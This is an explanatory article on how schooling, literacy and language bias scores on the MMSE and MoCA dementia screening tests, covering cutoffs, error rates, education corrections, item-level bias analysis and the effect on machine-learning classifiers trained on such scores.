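# Education and language bias in the MMSE and MoCA, and in machine-learning classifiers trained on their scores

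## What the MMSE and MoCA ask, and what bias in a test means

The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) are tests of memory and thinking that doctors use to screen older people for dementia. Dementia is a decline in memory, language or other mental abilities that interferes with independence in daily life. Each test takes about ten minutes and gives a score from 0 to 30, where higher is better. The psychiatrist Marshal Folstein and two colleagues published the MMSE in 1975. The MoCA followed in 2005 and is harder, because the neurologist Ziad Nasreddine and colleagues designed it to detect mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline that does not interfere with independence. Some people with MCI develop dementia, and some return to normal.

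People with little schooling, people who cannot read and people who take the MMSE or MoCA in a second language often score lower than others whose brains are equally healthy. Much of this gap comes from what the tests ask. Researchers train computer programs on these scores to recognise dementia, and a program can learn the gap along with the signs of disease.

### The questions and their points

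Orientation questions make up a third of the MMSE's points. The examiner asks for the year, season, month, date and day, then for the state, county, town, hospital and floor, at one point each. Next the examiner names three objects and the person repeats them (3 points). To test attention and calculation, the examiner has the person count down from 100 in sevens for five answers or spell "world" backwards (5). The person then recalls the three objects (3). The language tasks on 21st Century Neurology's *Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE)* (2000), a printed form of the test, are naming a watch and a pencil (2), repeating "no ifs, ands, or buts" (1), carrying out a three-stage command with a sheet of paper (3), reading the words "close your eyes" and obeying them (1), and writing a sentence (1). The last point is for copying two overlapping pentagons. The University of Toronto's *Mini-Mental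 State Examination (MMSE)* gives this point only if all ten angles are present and two of them intersect. It accepts bad grammar in the written sentence as long as the sentence has a subject and a verb and makes sense.

The MoCA gives fewer points to orientation (6) than the MMSE and more to planning, drawing and abstract thought. The person first draws a line that alternates between numbers and letters, from 1 to A to 2 to B and so on (1 point), copies a cube (1), and draws a clock with its hands at ten past eleven (3). They then name a lion, a rhinoceros and a camel from pictures (3). The examiner reads out five words twice and asks for them again some minutes later (5). In between, the person repeats five digits forwards and three backwards (2), taps at every letter A in a spoken list (1), and does the serial sevens, as in the MMSE but for 3 points. They also repeat two long sentences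 word for word (2), try to produce at least eleven words that begin with F in a minute (1), and explain what the two things in each of two pairs have in common (2). *Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) Version 8.1 Administration and Scoring Instructions* (Nasreddine, 2017) gives a point for saying that a ruler and a watch are both measuring instruments, but none for "they have numbers".

Several of these tasks, such as reading, writing and subtraction, are school exercises. A person who never went to school has also had little practice at copying a geometric figure, using the alphabet as an ordered list or sorting words by their first letter. Naugle and Kawczak (1989), in *Limitations of the Mini-Mental State Examination*, describe a factor analysis, a method that groups questions people tend to pass or fail together. An "educational" group (reading, writing, serial sevens) and a "recent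 memory" group (recall and orientation) together accounted for 66% of the variation in MMSE scores.

Cardoso, Barros and colleagues, in *Different MMSE domains are associated to cognitive decline and education*, studied 1,043 people in Lisbon who were healthy or had MCI or dementia. Scores for copying the pentagons varied only with schooling, while scores for orientation, recall and language varied only with diagnosis. Calculation scores varied with both, even though the Portuguese version uses an easier subtraction, threes from thirty, because many people could not have managed the original. The two analyses disagree about reading and writing, which count as language in the Lisbon study. One reason may be that Cardoso and colleagues excluded people who could not read, for whom those two points matter most.

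Serial sevens, reading, writing and copying account for 8 of the MMSE's 30 points, so someone who misses all 8 and gets everything else right scores 22.

### The cutoffs and the extra point

On the MMSE, a score below 24, such as 22, conventionally counts as a sign of impairment. This threshold, called the cutoff, goes back to a small group of 63 healthy older people in the original study, who scored between 24 and 30, as Naugle and Kawczak recount. Later research settled on the same cutoff.

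The MoCA's original cutoff treats a score below 26 as a sign of impairment. Nasreddine, Phillips and colleagues (2005), in *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, MoCA*, gave both tests to 94 people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), 93 with mild Alzheimer's disease and 90 healthy volunteers, in and near Montreal. A MoCA cutoff of 26 gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms. With both tests' cutoffs set at 26, the MoCA detected 90% of the people with MCI and the MMSE detected 18%. The MoCA also flagged 13% of the healthy volunteers, while the MMSE flagged none. These figures probably overstate the MoCA's accuracy slightly, because the researchers chose its cutoff using the same people they then used to measure its accuracy.

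The education correction comes from the same sample. People with 12 or fewer years of schooling tended to do worse, so the researchers added one point to their totals unless they already had 30. The healthy volunteers averaged 13.3 years of school, with a standard deviation of 3.4, so very few of them can have had only three or four years. Yet the rule adds one point both for people who never attended school and for people who left after twelfth grade. MoCA Cognition, which distributes the test, counts years of school after kindergarten, regardless of the qualification earned. Some versions of the test use a different correction or none. Later studies, discussed in the next section, found that one point was too small a correction for many people.

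### From a score to a decision

Neither test provides a diagnosis. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that judges the evidence for screening, says in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020) that a positive result should lead to further testing. That testing can include blood tests, brain scans and a full medical and neuropsychological evaluation.

That second step, the diagnostic assessment, often finds that people with low scores don't have dementia. For *The Meaning of Cognitive Impairment in the Elderly* (Folstein, Anthony and colleagues, 1985), interviewers gave the MMSE to people in households in eastern Baltimore, and psychiatrists then examined some of them. Of the 121 older people they examined who had scored 23 or less, 26% had dementia, 33% had no diagnosable condition, and the rest had other conditions, such as delirium or an alcohol problem. The psychiatrists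 deliberately saw more people with suspected disorders, so the share of low scorers with no diagnosable condition was probably higher in the general population. Many people who screen positive never have a diagnostic assessment. In a screening trial of 4,005 people that the USPSTF reviewed, 66% of those who screened positive refused it.

Clinicians and researchers also base some decisions directly on the scores. MoCA Cognition's training certificate has been optional since December 2025 for clinicians who use only the total score, to screen, triage or refer patients. Drug trials also use scores to select participants. Independence Blue Cross, an American insurer, describes pivotal trials of an Alzheimer's treatment that admitted people with MMSE scores of 24 to 30.

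Insurers use MMSE and MoCA scores to decide who gets lecanemab (sold as Leqembi), an antibody that targets the amyloid plaques of Alzheimer's disease and may slow its symptoms. UnitedHealthcare's *Leqembi® (Lecanemab-Irmb)* (2026), a policy in force since April 2026, requires a record of an MMSE of 20 to 30, a MoCA of 17 to 30, or a qualifying result on another listed measure. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma (2026) requires an MMSE of 22 to 30 or a rating of 0.5 or 1 on the Clinical Dementia Rating, a scale of dementia severity. A patient with an MMSE of 21 would therefore meet UnitedHealthcare's requirement on that score alone but would need a qualifying clinical rating for Blue Cross. Medicare's *Monoclonal antibodies for treating early Alzheimer's disease* makes payment depend on the doctor collecting evidence for a study or registry.

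### Counting the errors

A test can make two kinds of error, which a table of counts shows separately. In *MMSE in primary care practice*, Tortora, Teixeira and colleagues (2025) tested 390 older patients in northern Portugal, 91% of whom had four years of schooling or fewer. For 154 of the patients, they knew whether a doctor had already diagnosed dementia.

| | Dementia diagnosed | No dementia diagnosed | Total |
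|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE below 24 | 37 true positives | 34 false positives | 71 |
| MMSE 24 or above | 16 false negatives | 67 true negatives | 83 |
| Total | 53 | 101 | 154 |

Sensitivity is the share of impaired people whom the test catches, here 37 of 53, or 70%. The false negative rate is the rest of that column, 16 of 53, or 30%. Specificity is the share of unimpaired people whom the test clears, 67 of 101, or 66%, and the false positive rate is what remains, 34%. (The paper's abstract has 0.50 and 0.82 for sensitivity and specificity at this cutoff, which do not fit its own counts.)

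Lowering the cutoff reduces false positives but misses more impaired people. When Tortora and colleagues lowered it to 21, false positives fell from 34 to 18 and missed cases rose from 16 to 23. The AUC, which was 0.75 in their study, summarizes performance over all possible cutoffs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen impaired person ranks as more impaired than a randomly chosen unimpaired one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC doesn't depend on any particular cutoff, a test can have a fairly high AUC in two groups and still produce very different rates of false positives and missed cases in each when both groups share a cutoff.

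The chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common dementia is among the people tested. In the table, about half of the 71 people who tested positive had dementia, but dementia was common in this group, with a third of the 154 people diagnosed. If 10% of people had dementia, roughly the USPSTF's figure for Americans aged 75 to 84, the same error rates would give 70 true positives and 303 false positives per 1,000 people tested, so fewer than one positive in five would be correct.

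Error rates also vary from place to place. The USPSTF pooled 14 studies with cutoffs at or next to the conventional one and found a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.90. The review *Cognitive tests to help diagnose dementia in symptomatic people in primary care* compares two studies of people without symptoms, both with a cutoff of 24. Sensitivity was 0.81 and specificity 0.65 in Brazil, compared with 0.37 and 0.95 in Australia. Dementia was more common in the Brazilian sample, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

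A false positive can bring more tests, worry, and the label of an illness that usually gets worse. Studies conflict on whether people who know of such a diagnosis become more depressed. A false negative can delay the discovery of a treatable cause and leave a family less time to plan. Naugle and Kawczak note that some specialists think missed cases are far worse than false positives. In *The mini-mental state examination score and the clinical diagnosis of dementia*, Kukull, Larson and colleagues (1994) found that a cutoff of 24 missed 37% of dementia cases among American patients who already had complaints, so they proposed 26 or 27 for referral where the aim is to miss few cases.

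That reasoning is weaker for people without symptoms. The USPSTF found that no trial had clearly shown a benefit from early detection, and it called the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening. Its *Final Research Plan* (2025) describes how it will review the evidence again.

When a score is used to decide drug eligibility, one that is too low because of the patient's schooling makes mild illness look advanced, and the patient loses access to treatment. A score can also be misleadingly high. Naugle and Kawczak describe a 69-year-old lawyer with 18 years of education who scored 27 even though his delayed recall was profoundly impaired after a cardiac arrest.

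### Bias and real difference

Anthony, LeResche and colleagues (1982), in *Limits of the 'Mini-Mental State' as a screening test for dementia*, compared MMSE results with a psychiatrist's diagnoses of patients on a hospital ward. The test's specificity was 82%, but all of the false positives were patients with less than nine years of education. The false positive rate among patients with more schooling was therefore zero.

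Measurement bias is a difference in scores between groups whose members have the same underlying ability. Suppose two women have equally good memories and no disease. One finished school and scores 28. The other never went to school and scores 22 because she loses points for reading, writing, copying and three of the subtractions. That six-point difference is measurement bias. If the second woman instead scored 22 because she no longer knew the date and could not recall the three objects, her low score would reflect illness. If illness is more common among people with little schooling, their average score will be lower even on an unbiased test. This is plausible because the USPSTF lists low education among the risk factors for cognitive impairment.

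A gap in average scores therefore doesn't show whether a test is biased. Comparing people with the same diagnosis, as Anthony and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Healthy people in one group might have lower average ability without any disease, and they would then score nearer the cutoff even if the test measured them accurately. Folstein and colleagues wrote in 1985 that lack of education can "limit the expression of cognitive capacity and perhaps limit cognitive capacity as well". Only the first effect, in which people score below their actual capacity, is a fault in the test.

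The comparison also needs a diagnosis made independently of the test. If the diagnosis shares the test's bias, a healthy person with a low score is counted as a true positive instead of a false positive. The Baltimore psychiatrists did not know the household scores, but they gave their own MMSE before making a diagnosis. In Montreal, Nasreddine and colleagues did not use the MoCA in the diagnosis, and they checked memory loss against norms for age and education.

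### Why the scores end up in machine learning

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, here impaired and unimpaired, using a rule it learns from examples. Its features are the facts it receives about each person, such as age, test answers, measurements from a brain scan or the length of pauses in speech. Its label is the answer it is trained to reproduce. A developer can use an MMSE score as a feature for predicting a doctor's diagnosis, or as the label for a program that predicts the score from recorded speech.

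Both uses are attractive because the scores are easy to get. A diagnosis takes specialists and often a scan, while the MoCA takes one sheet of paper, ten minutes and an examiner who can follow instructions. MoCA Cognition offers the test in nearly 100 languages. Often the scores have already been collected. *MoCA*, a set of instructions for examiners, is part of the protocol that TalkBank, an archive of recorded speech, uses to gather data on dementia. But if the healthy woman's 22 is used as a label, it trains the program to classify her as impaired. If it is used as a feature, the program can't distinguish it from a sick person's 22 unless it also has data on her schooling and enough training examples from people like her.

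## How schooling and literacy shift scores and diagnoses

### Scores in the general population

In surveys from the early 1980s, at least half of American adults with four years of school or fewer scored below the MMSE's cutoff of 24. Crum, Anthony and colleagues (1993), in *Population-based norms for the Mini-Mental State Examination by age and educational level*, reported the scores of 18,056 adults from households in New Haven, Baltimore, St Louis, Durham and Los Angeles. The median score was 29 for people with nine or more years of school, 26 for those with five to eight years and 22 for those with four or fewer.

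Part of that seven-point gap probably comes from age. The median was 29 among people aged 18 to 24 and 25 among those aged 80 and over, and the oldest Americans at that time had generally spent the fewest years at school. Dementia may explain another part, because the medians include people who had it, and it may have been more common among those with little schooling. Crum and colleagues did not determine what caused the variation.

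Disease is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. A median barely moves when a small minority of a group scores very low. For illness alone to lower the median from 29 to 22, nearly half of the people with little schooling would have had to be impaired, in a sample that included adults as young as 18. Age, measurement bias and lifelong differences in ability could also contribute, but a survey of scores can't separate their effects.

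Huppert, Cabelli and Matthews (2005), in *Brief cognitive assessment in a UK population sample*, left out people with dementia when they drew up norms, the range of scores to expect from people without the disease. They used a survey of about 12,000 people aged 65 and over in England and Wales. Within each sex and age band, they compared people who had nine or fewer years of schooling with those who had more. The median scores differed by one point in eight of the ten comparisons and by two points in the other two.

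This gap is smaller than the American one partly because the comparison holds age roughly constant and excludes dementia. The schooling bands are also much broader. "Nine years or fewer" includes both people who never attended school and those who left at 14, though most were probably near the upper end because Britain had compulsory schooling. The British figures are therefore weak evidence about people with three or four years of school.

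Even a small difference in median scores can affect how many people the cutoff flags. Among women aged 80 to 84 without dementia, a quarter of those with less schooling scored 22 or lower, so the usual cutoff would flag at least a quarter of them. Among women of the same age with more schooling, the 25th percentile was 24, which is a pass, so the cutoff would flag no more than a quarter.

### False positives after the extra point

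White, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Formal Education Level on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment*, compared MoCA scores with full assessments of volunteers from two American research programmes, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) and the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC). ADNI's volunteers are mostly well educated, and developers often use its data to train dementia models. NACC pools records from about 36 research centres. Clinicians had judged 1,326 of the volunteers in the study cognitively intact.

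Even with the extra point, the MoCA's original cutoff flagged 45.3% of cognitively intact people with 12 or fewer years of school (specificity 55%) and 32.8% of those with more (specificity 67%), so the share was 1.4 times as high in the less schooled group. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, depressive symptoms, high blood pressure and several other factors, that group's odds of a false positive were 1.78 times as high. The paper describes these people as nearly twice as likely to be misclassified, which overstates the difference because odds ratios exaggerate differences when an outcome is common.

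Hidden Alzheimer's disease probably doesn't explain the difference. Scans or spinal fluid tests found raised amyloid, the protein in Alzheimer's plaques, in 17% of the less schooled group and 21% of the others. High blood pressure, which can damage the brain in other ways, was more common among the less schooled (56% against 41%), but the odds ratio is already adjusted for it.

Among people without raised amyloid, those with less and more schooling performed differently on four MoCA tasks: copying the cube, subtracting sevens, listing words that begin with F and explaining what two things have in common. These tasks account for 7 of the test's 30 points. When White and colleagues dropped them and set a new cutoff of 19 or below, the test flagged 36.7% of the less schooled and 35% of the more schooled. It detected 80% of people with MCI and correctly classified 65% of intact people. The two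 groups' rates were close partly because the test now flagged slightly more people with long schooling than before. The researchers had also kept the extra point for people with less schooling, and without it the results looked much like those for the ordinary MoCA.

This study probably understates the problem for people who left school early. ADNI admits only people with at least six years of education, and 48 of its 485 cognitively intact participants in the analysis had 12 years or fewer, so the study mostly compares people who finished high school with people who went on to college.

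Other samples have produced far higher false positive rates. Pinto, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Cutoff Scores for Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, tested 229 people aged 65 and over in Recife, Brazil, all with at least four years of school. A psychiatrist, a neuropsychologist and a geriatrician agreed on each diagnosis, and the therapist who gave the MoCA did not attend their meeting. With the original cutoff of 26, the test detected everyone who had MCI or mild Alzheimer's disease, but it also flagged 86 of the 110 healthy people, a specificity of 22%.

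Much lower cutoffs worked better in Recife. For people with 4 to 12 years of school, counting scores below 20 as a sign of impairment gave a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 84%. For people with more than 12 years, the best cutoff was 21, with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 95%. The paper's abstract has the two cutoffs the wrong way round. Pinto and colleagues chose and tested the cutoffs on the same people, so these figures probably overstate accuracy somewhat. The group with more than 12 years of school also included only 27 people with an impairment.

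In *Is the Montreal cognitive assessment culturally valid*, Stimmel, Orkaby and colleagues (2024) studied 231 primary care patients in the Bronx aged 65 and over who had concerns about their memory or thinking. About half took the MoCA in English and half in Spanish. After further tests, a neuropsychologist judged 90 of the patients cognitively normal. A published cutoff of 23 or below, which is more lenient than the original, still flagged 79% of those 90.

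The best cutoffs for the Bronx patients were 18.5 on the English version (sensitivity 65%, specificity 77%) and 16.5 on the Spanish version (64% and 73%). They reduce false positives to about a quarter of unimpaired patients but miss more than a third of those with MCI or dementia. No cutoff could have done very well, because scores in the normal and MCI groups overlapped heavily. The normal group averaged 19.9 and the MCI group 16.6, with a standard deviation of about 4 in each. The AUC was about 0.79 in both languages, according to AJMC's *Lowered MoCA Cut Points Enhance Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2024), a news report on the study.

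Recent work has moved away from a cutoff of 26 but has not settled on a replacement. *Automated MoCA scoring for Arabic speakers using hybrid AI* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that recommended a cutoff of 24, based on 55 studies with 17,343 unimpaired people and 8,413 with a form of MCI that affects memory. The same cutoff gave a 79% false positive rate in the Bronx. *Normative Data for the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) in Mexican Adults* (2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that 26 may be too high for several conditions and that the one-point education adjustment is insufficient. Its own norms use regression, which can estimate an expected score for each person instead of adding one point for everyone below a set level of education.

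### How many points schooling is worth

*Use of the MoCA in Detecting Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Zhou, Ortiz and colleagues, 2015) compared several sizes of correction for schooling in 50 Spanish-speaking participants at a research centre in Los Angeles. A third of them had fewer than six years of school. The researchers removed the effect of diagnosis from each person's score, then plotted what remained against years of schooling. If a correction fully removed the influence of schooling, the line would be flat.

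Zhou and colleagues tried the original one-point rule and two versions of a later proposal from the MoCA's developers, who suggested adding one point for 10 to 12 years of school and two points for 4 to 9. The developers gave no figure for people with fewer than four years, so one version added two points for them and the other added three. Zhou and colleagues derived the fourth correction from their own plot.

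| Points added | Remaining effect of each year of school, in points | AUC for dementia | Best cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.926 | 18 | 91% | 81% |
| 1 for 12 years or fewer | 0.20 | 0.928 | 19 | 91% | 81% |
| 1 for 10–12 years, 2 for under 10 | 0.14 | 0.931 | 20 | 96% | 81% |
| 1 for 10–12 years, 2 for 4–9, 3 for under 4 | 0.09 | 0.937 | 20 | 96% | 81% |
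| 4 for 5 years or fewer, none for others | 0.07 | 0.934 | 20 | 96% | 74% |

Scores rise by 0.27 points with each year of schooling, so someone who never went to school would score about three points lower than someone with the same diagnosis and 12 years of schooling. The one-point rule removed only about a quarter of that effect. Zhou and colleagues concluded that people with fewer than six years of schooling needed three or four points added to their scores.

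The evidence for that number is weak. Only six of the 50 participants were unimpaired, so the researchers could measure accuracy for dementia but not for MCI. The difference between a sensitivity of 91% and 96% is one patient. The fourth correction fits the plot well partly because the researchers based it on that plot. It also creates an odd cutoff, where a person with five years of school gains four points and a person with six gains none.

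The AUC hardly changed from one correction to the next. Each correction adds the same number of points to everyone with similar schooling, so their ranking relative to each other stays the same. A correction can alter the AUC only by changing how people with different schooling rank against each other, but it can still greatly change who falls below a fixed cutoff.

Huppert and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from correcting the MMSE either. When they flagged the lowest-scoring tenth for each age and sex, they caught 80% of people with dementia and wrongly flagged 8% of those without it. When they also set separate cutoffs for each schooling band, the figures were 78% and 8%. This surprised them, but schooling moved the medians by only a point or two in that sample, so a correction could have little effect. Their comparison also pools all the schooling bands, so it can't show whether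 the correction spread the errors more evenly across them, which can happen without changing the total.

Portuguese norms for the MoCA imply a much larger correction for schooling than the one point added under the original rule. *To adjust or not to adjust* gives their cutoffs as 16 for people with 1 to 4 years of school, 20 for 5 to 9 years, 22 for 10 to 12 years and 24 for more than 12. Each cutoff is 1.5 standard deviations below the average for people of similar schooling, and would flag about 7% of them if scores followed a bell curve. Someone with three years of school who scores 17 passes under these norms, but under the original rule would get one extra point and still be eight short of 26.

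Cutoffs based on norms keep false-positive rates similar across schooling bands, but they don't measure how many cases the test misses. If healthy people with little schooling score near the bottom of the test's range, a cutoff low enough to pass most of them as healthy will also pass many people who are ill.

### Missed cases among people with long schooling

The opposite error affects people with many years of schooling. Ranson, Kuźma and colleagues (2018), in *Predictors of dementia misclassification when using brief cognitive assessments*, compared the MMSE with two other short tests in 824 Americans aged 70 and over, 291 of whom an expert panel had judged to have dementia. In the Memory Impairment Screen, people recall four words, with hints if they need them. In the animal naming test, they list as many animals as they can in a minute.

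| Test and cutoff | Missed cases, out of 291 | False positives, out of 533 | Sensitivity | Specificity | All people misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE below 24 | 20 | 153 | 93% | 71% | 21% |
| Memory Impairment Screen below 5 | 52 | 78 | 82% | 85% | 16% |
| Animal naming below 9 | 63 | 56 | 78% | 90% | 14% |

The MMSE had the highest AUC of the three, at 0.94, but misclassified the most people, because so many without dementia scored below 24. The study deliberately recruited many people with poor cognition. At the 13.9% rate of dementia that Ranson and colleagues assumed for Americans over 70, only about a third of people scoring below 24 on the MMSE would have dementia.

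Schooling predicted both false positives and missed cases only on the MMSE. Each extra year of school multiplied the odds of a false positive by 0.77 and the odds of a missed case by 1.23. Over four extra years, the odds of a false positive would fall by almost two thirds and the odds of a missed case would more than double. Schooling predicted neither error on the Memory Impairment Screen. On animal naming, people with more schooling were misclassified less often overall, but schooling did not clearly predict false positives or missed cases separately.

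The result for missed cases is the less certain of the two because it rests on only 20 people. It lost statistical significance when the researchers weighted the sample to match the general population, although its direction stayed the same. Ranson and colleagues also cite an earlier American study in which the MMSE missed more cases among people with 16 or more years of education.

Of the 153 people whom the MMSE wrongly flagged for dementia, 114 had some cognitive impairment short of dementia. They were false positives by the study's definition, but a doctor might well have wanted to find them. The expert panel had seen the MMSE results when it made its diagnoses, which probably makes all the tests look more accurate than they are.

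The MMSE can miss decline in people who start well above the cutoff, because they can lose several points and still pass. In the British norms, a man in his late sixties with more than nine years of schooling typically scores 29, so he could lose five points and still pass at 24. A woman over 85 with less schooling typically scores 24 and fails if she loses one point. The MMSE also has too few hard questions to detect a small decline in someone who started with a high score. Almost a quarter of the British sample scored 29 or 30.

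The MoCA is harder than the MMSE, so fewer people score near the maximum. Guerrero‐Berroa, Love and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment and the Mini‐Mental State Examination*, note that earlier research found the MoCA better than the MMSE at identifying impairment, especially among people with a lot of schooling. The MoCA's difficulty also produces the false positives in Recife and the Bronx.

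### People who cannot read

A person who cannot read loses the MMSE's two points for reading and writing. In *The Mini Mental State Examination*, Kochhann, Varela and colleagues (2010) compared cutoffs in 162 people with dementia and 806 healthy people in southern Brazil. The best cutoff was 21 for illiterate people, 22 for those with little schooling, 23 for the middle group and 24 for the most schooled. The cutoff of 21 correctly classified 93% of the illiterate people with dementia and 82% of the healthy ones, and was about as accurate as the other groups' cutoffs.

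The MMSE can therefore work for people who cannot read, at least for detecting dementia, but the right cutoff varies by place. Tavares-Júnior, de Souza and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Assessment Tools for Screening Older Adults With Low Levels of Education*, reviewed 36 studies from 17 countries. In a Turkish study, the best cutoff for dementia among people with little schooling was between 17 and 18, with 95% sensitivity and 83% specificity. In a Chinese study, the cutoff was also 17 for people with less than four years of school. A score of 19 would pass in both studies but fail under the cutoff for illiterate people in southern Brazil. The groups aren't identical, since some people with two or three years of school can read, but they are similar enough for the difference in cutoffs to matter.

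Milder impairment is much harder to detect. In the Turkish study, the best MMSE cutoff for MCI in the same schooling group had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 55%, not much better than chance. The MoCA, although designed to detect MCI, has a similar problem. The review *Screening for cognitive impairment among individuals aged 60 years or over* describes a Brazilian survey of 630 people, 14% of whom were illiterate and another 29% of whom had one to three years of school. A MoCA cutoff of 15 separated dementia from normal cognition with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 77%. For impairment short of dementia, a cutoff of 19, seven points below the original, had a sensitivity of 84% but a specificity of only 49%.

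Zhou and colleagues cite a Colombian study with comparable scores. People without dementia who were illiterate or had not finished primary school averaged 17.0 on the MoCA, those who had finished primary school 18.9, and those with more schooling 21.6. Even the most schooled group averaged more than four points below the original cutoff. The researchers found that schooling influenced the clock drawing and the same four tasks that White and colleagues identified.

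*The Figure Memory Test* describes 51 cognitively unimpaired people in Catanduva, Brazil, 23 of them illiterate. The illiterate group scored lower on the MMSE, naming pictures, remembering a list of words, drawing a clock and listing animals. On remembering pictures instead of words, the two groups did equally well, both immediately and after a delay. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, if the illiterate group had generally worse memory, they should have done worse on the pictures too.

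Few validation studies include people with little or no schooling. *Systematic Review of the Diagnostic Validity of Brief Cognitive Screenings* covers research up to 2018 on short tests for Spanish speakers in Latin America. Thirteen studies met its criteria, and none included an illiterate population. Most of the samples averaged about 10 years of education. Pinto and colleagues excluded everyone with less than four years of education and advised against using their cutoffs for that group. Tavares-Júnior and colleagues also found few studies of people with four years of schooling or fewer, and they cite an estimate of 758 million illiterate adults worldwide.

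### Years of school and what people learned there

Years of schooling are a crude measure of what a person learned. In Montreal, where the healthy volunteers averaged 13.3 years, the MoCA cutoff was 26. In Recife, the best cutoff for people with more than 12 years was 21. In the Bronx, the best cutoff was 18.5 for people who took the English version, who averaged 12.6 years. The cutoffs differed by up to 7.5 points even though the groups had roughly similar amounts of schooling.

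School quality is one possible reason, but the studies also differ in other ways. The Bronx patients had raised concerns about their memory or thinking, while the Montreal comparison group were healthy volunteers. Translation, general health and the strictness of the diagnosis may also have contributed.

Comparisons within one sample avoid some of these problems. Ranson and colleagues found that illiteracy multiplied the odds of a false positive on the MMSE by 4.9, even after they accounted for years of schooling. This suggests that reading ability adds information beyond years of school. But the uncertainty range around that estimate ran from 1.5 to 16, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers weighted the sample to match the population. Recording illiteracy as yes or no also misses the difference between people who can read a little and people who read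 easily.

In the same analysis, Black participants had 3.6 times the odds of a false positive that white participants had, after the researchers accounted for years of schooling. Everyone in the sample was born before 1935, when many Black children in the American South attended segregated schools with less money and shorter terms. Eight years in such a school could well have involved less teaching than eight years in a white one. This is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the study did not measure school quality and so could not test it.

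In the Bronx study, years of schooling still helped explain differences in scores. People who took the English version scored 1.9 points higher on average than those who took the Spanish version, but they also had almost three more years of school. After the researchers adjusted for schooling, the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, according to AJMC.

Researchers would need to measure both reading level and years of school in the same unimpaired people to settle which predicts scores better. The American evidence on illiteracy suggests that adding reading level would improve on predictions from years of school alone, but it is too imprecise to show by how much.

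## Statistical tests of single questions for bias by schooling

People with little schooling might score lower because they struggle with a few school-like questions, or because they do worse across the whole test. To tell these patterns apart, researchers test each question separately for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF when people from different groups who have the same underlying ability differ in their probability of answering it correctly (Gibbons, Crane and colleagues, 2011, *Multiple, correlated covariates associated with differential item functioning (DIF)*).

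As with total scores, one group may pass a question less often simply because it has more illness. The question has differential item functioning (DIF) only if pass rates still differ between people of equal ability from the two groups.

### How the method works

Researchers first estimate each person's ability from the whole test. The simplest estimate is the total score. Many studies instead use item response theory, a family of statistical models that place people's ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In these models, the chance of a correct answer rises with the person's ability and falls with the question's difficulty.

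They then take one question and ask whether a person's group still helps to predict the answer once ability is known. A common tool is logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ability + c × group + d × (ability × group)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, so p / (1 − p) is the odds. Group is 1 for people with little schooling and 0 for everyone else. The starting level is a, and the effect of ability is b. Researchers usually fit the model without the last two terms, add them one at a time, and check whether each improves the predictions by more than chance would.

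If c and d are both zero, the question has no DIF. If only d is zero, the DIF is uniform, meaning that having little schooling changes the odds by the same factor at every level of ability. If d is not zero, the DIF is non-uniform, and the disadvantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises.

The following numbers for the pentagon question are invented. Ability is the total MMSE score minus 24, a is 1, b is 0.3 and c is −1.2. The value of d is 0 for uniform DIF and 0.2 for non-uniform DIF.

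| Total score | Chance of success, more schooling | Little schooling, uniform DIF | Little schooling, non-uniform DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| 24 | 73% | 45% | 45% |
| 28 | 90% | 73% | 86% |

With uniform differential item functioning (DIF), the odds of a correct answer for people with little schooling are 30% of the odds for others at every total score. They need a total of 28 to have the same chance of answering correctly as others with 24. With non-uniform DIF, the gap between the groups is widest at low total scores, nearly closes at 28 and disappears at 30.

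The procedure has a circular step, because the ability estimate comes from the same questions that are being tested for bias. If several questions are biased, the estimate is biased too, and fair questions can then appear biased. Every method therefore needs anchor questions, which work the same way in both groups and put both groups' scores on a common scale. Researchers often look for anchor questions by setting aside those that show DIF, re-estimating ability and testing again.

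Gibbons and colleagues stopped using flagged questions as anchors and gave each one a separate difficulty in each group, but still used the answers to estimate ability. Because a rejected anchor stayed in the test, they considered it worse to keep a biased anchor than to reject a fair one.

### Findings for the MMSE and MoCA

*Education and sex differences in the Mini-Mental State Examination* (Jones and Gallo, 2002) analysed the answers of 8,556 Americans aged 50 and over with an item response theory model. The data came from the same household surveys as the American norms, in which the median scores of the most and least schooled adults were seven points apart. Among people of equal ability, those with little schooling were more likely to fail six tasks: the first of the serial sevens, spelling "world" backwards, repeating "no ifs, ands, or buts", writing a sentence, naming the season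 and copying the pentagons.

Jones and Gallo estimated that ignoring DIF would overstate the difference in ability between the high- and low-education groups by only about 1.6%. That would be roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point gap, although their estimate is for underlying ability, not raw points. They concluded that biased questions were not a major source of the education gap, and that their results did not support adjusting total scores to eliminate it.

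In the same data, DIF accounted for 95% of the apparent difference between men and women. Women made more errors on the subtractions, and men made more on spelling and other language tasks. The method can therefore attribute most of a gap to biased questions. The percentage is probably high because men and women differed little, so even a small bias could explain nearly all of the difference.

A study in Granarolo, Italy, suggests that the MMSE is more biased. Researchers tested 495 residents over 61 and sorted the questions into ten bundles. Six bundles showed DIF by schooling, and four of those also showed it by age. Tasks requiring literacy were much harder for people with less education. DIF appeared at as few as three years of schooling.

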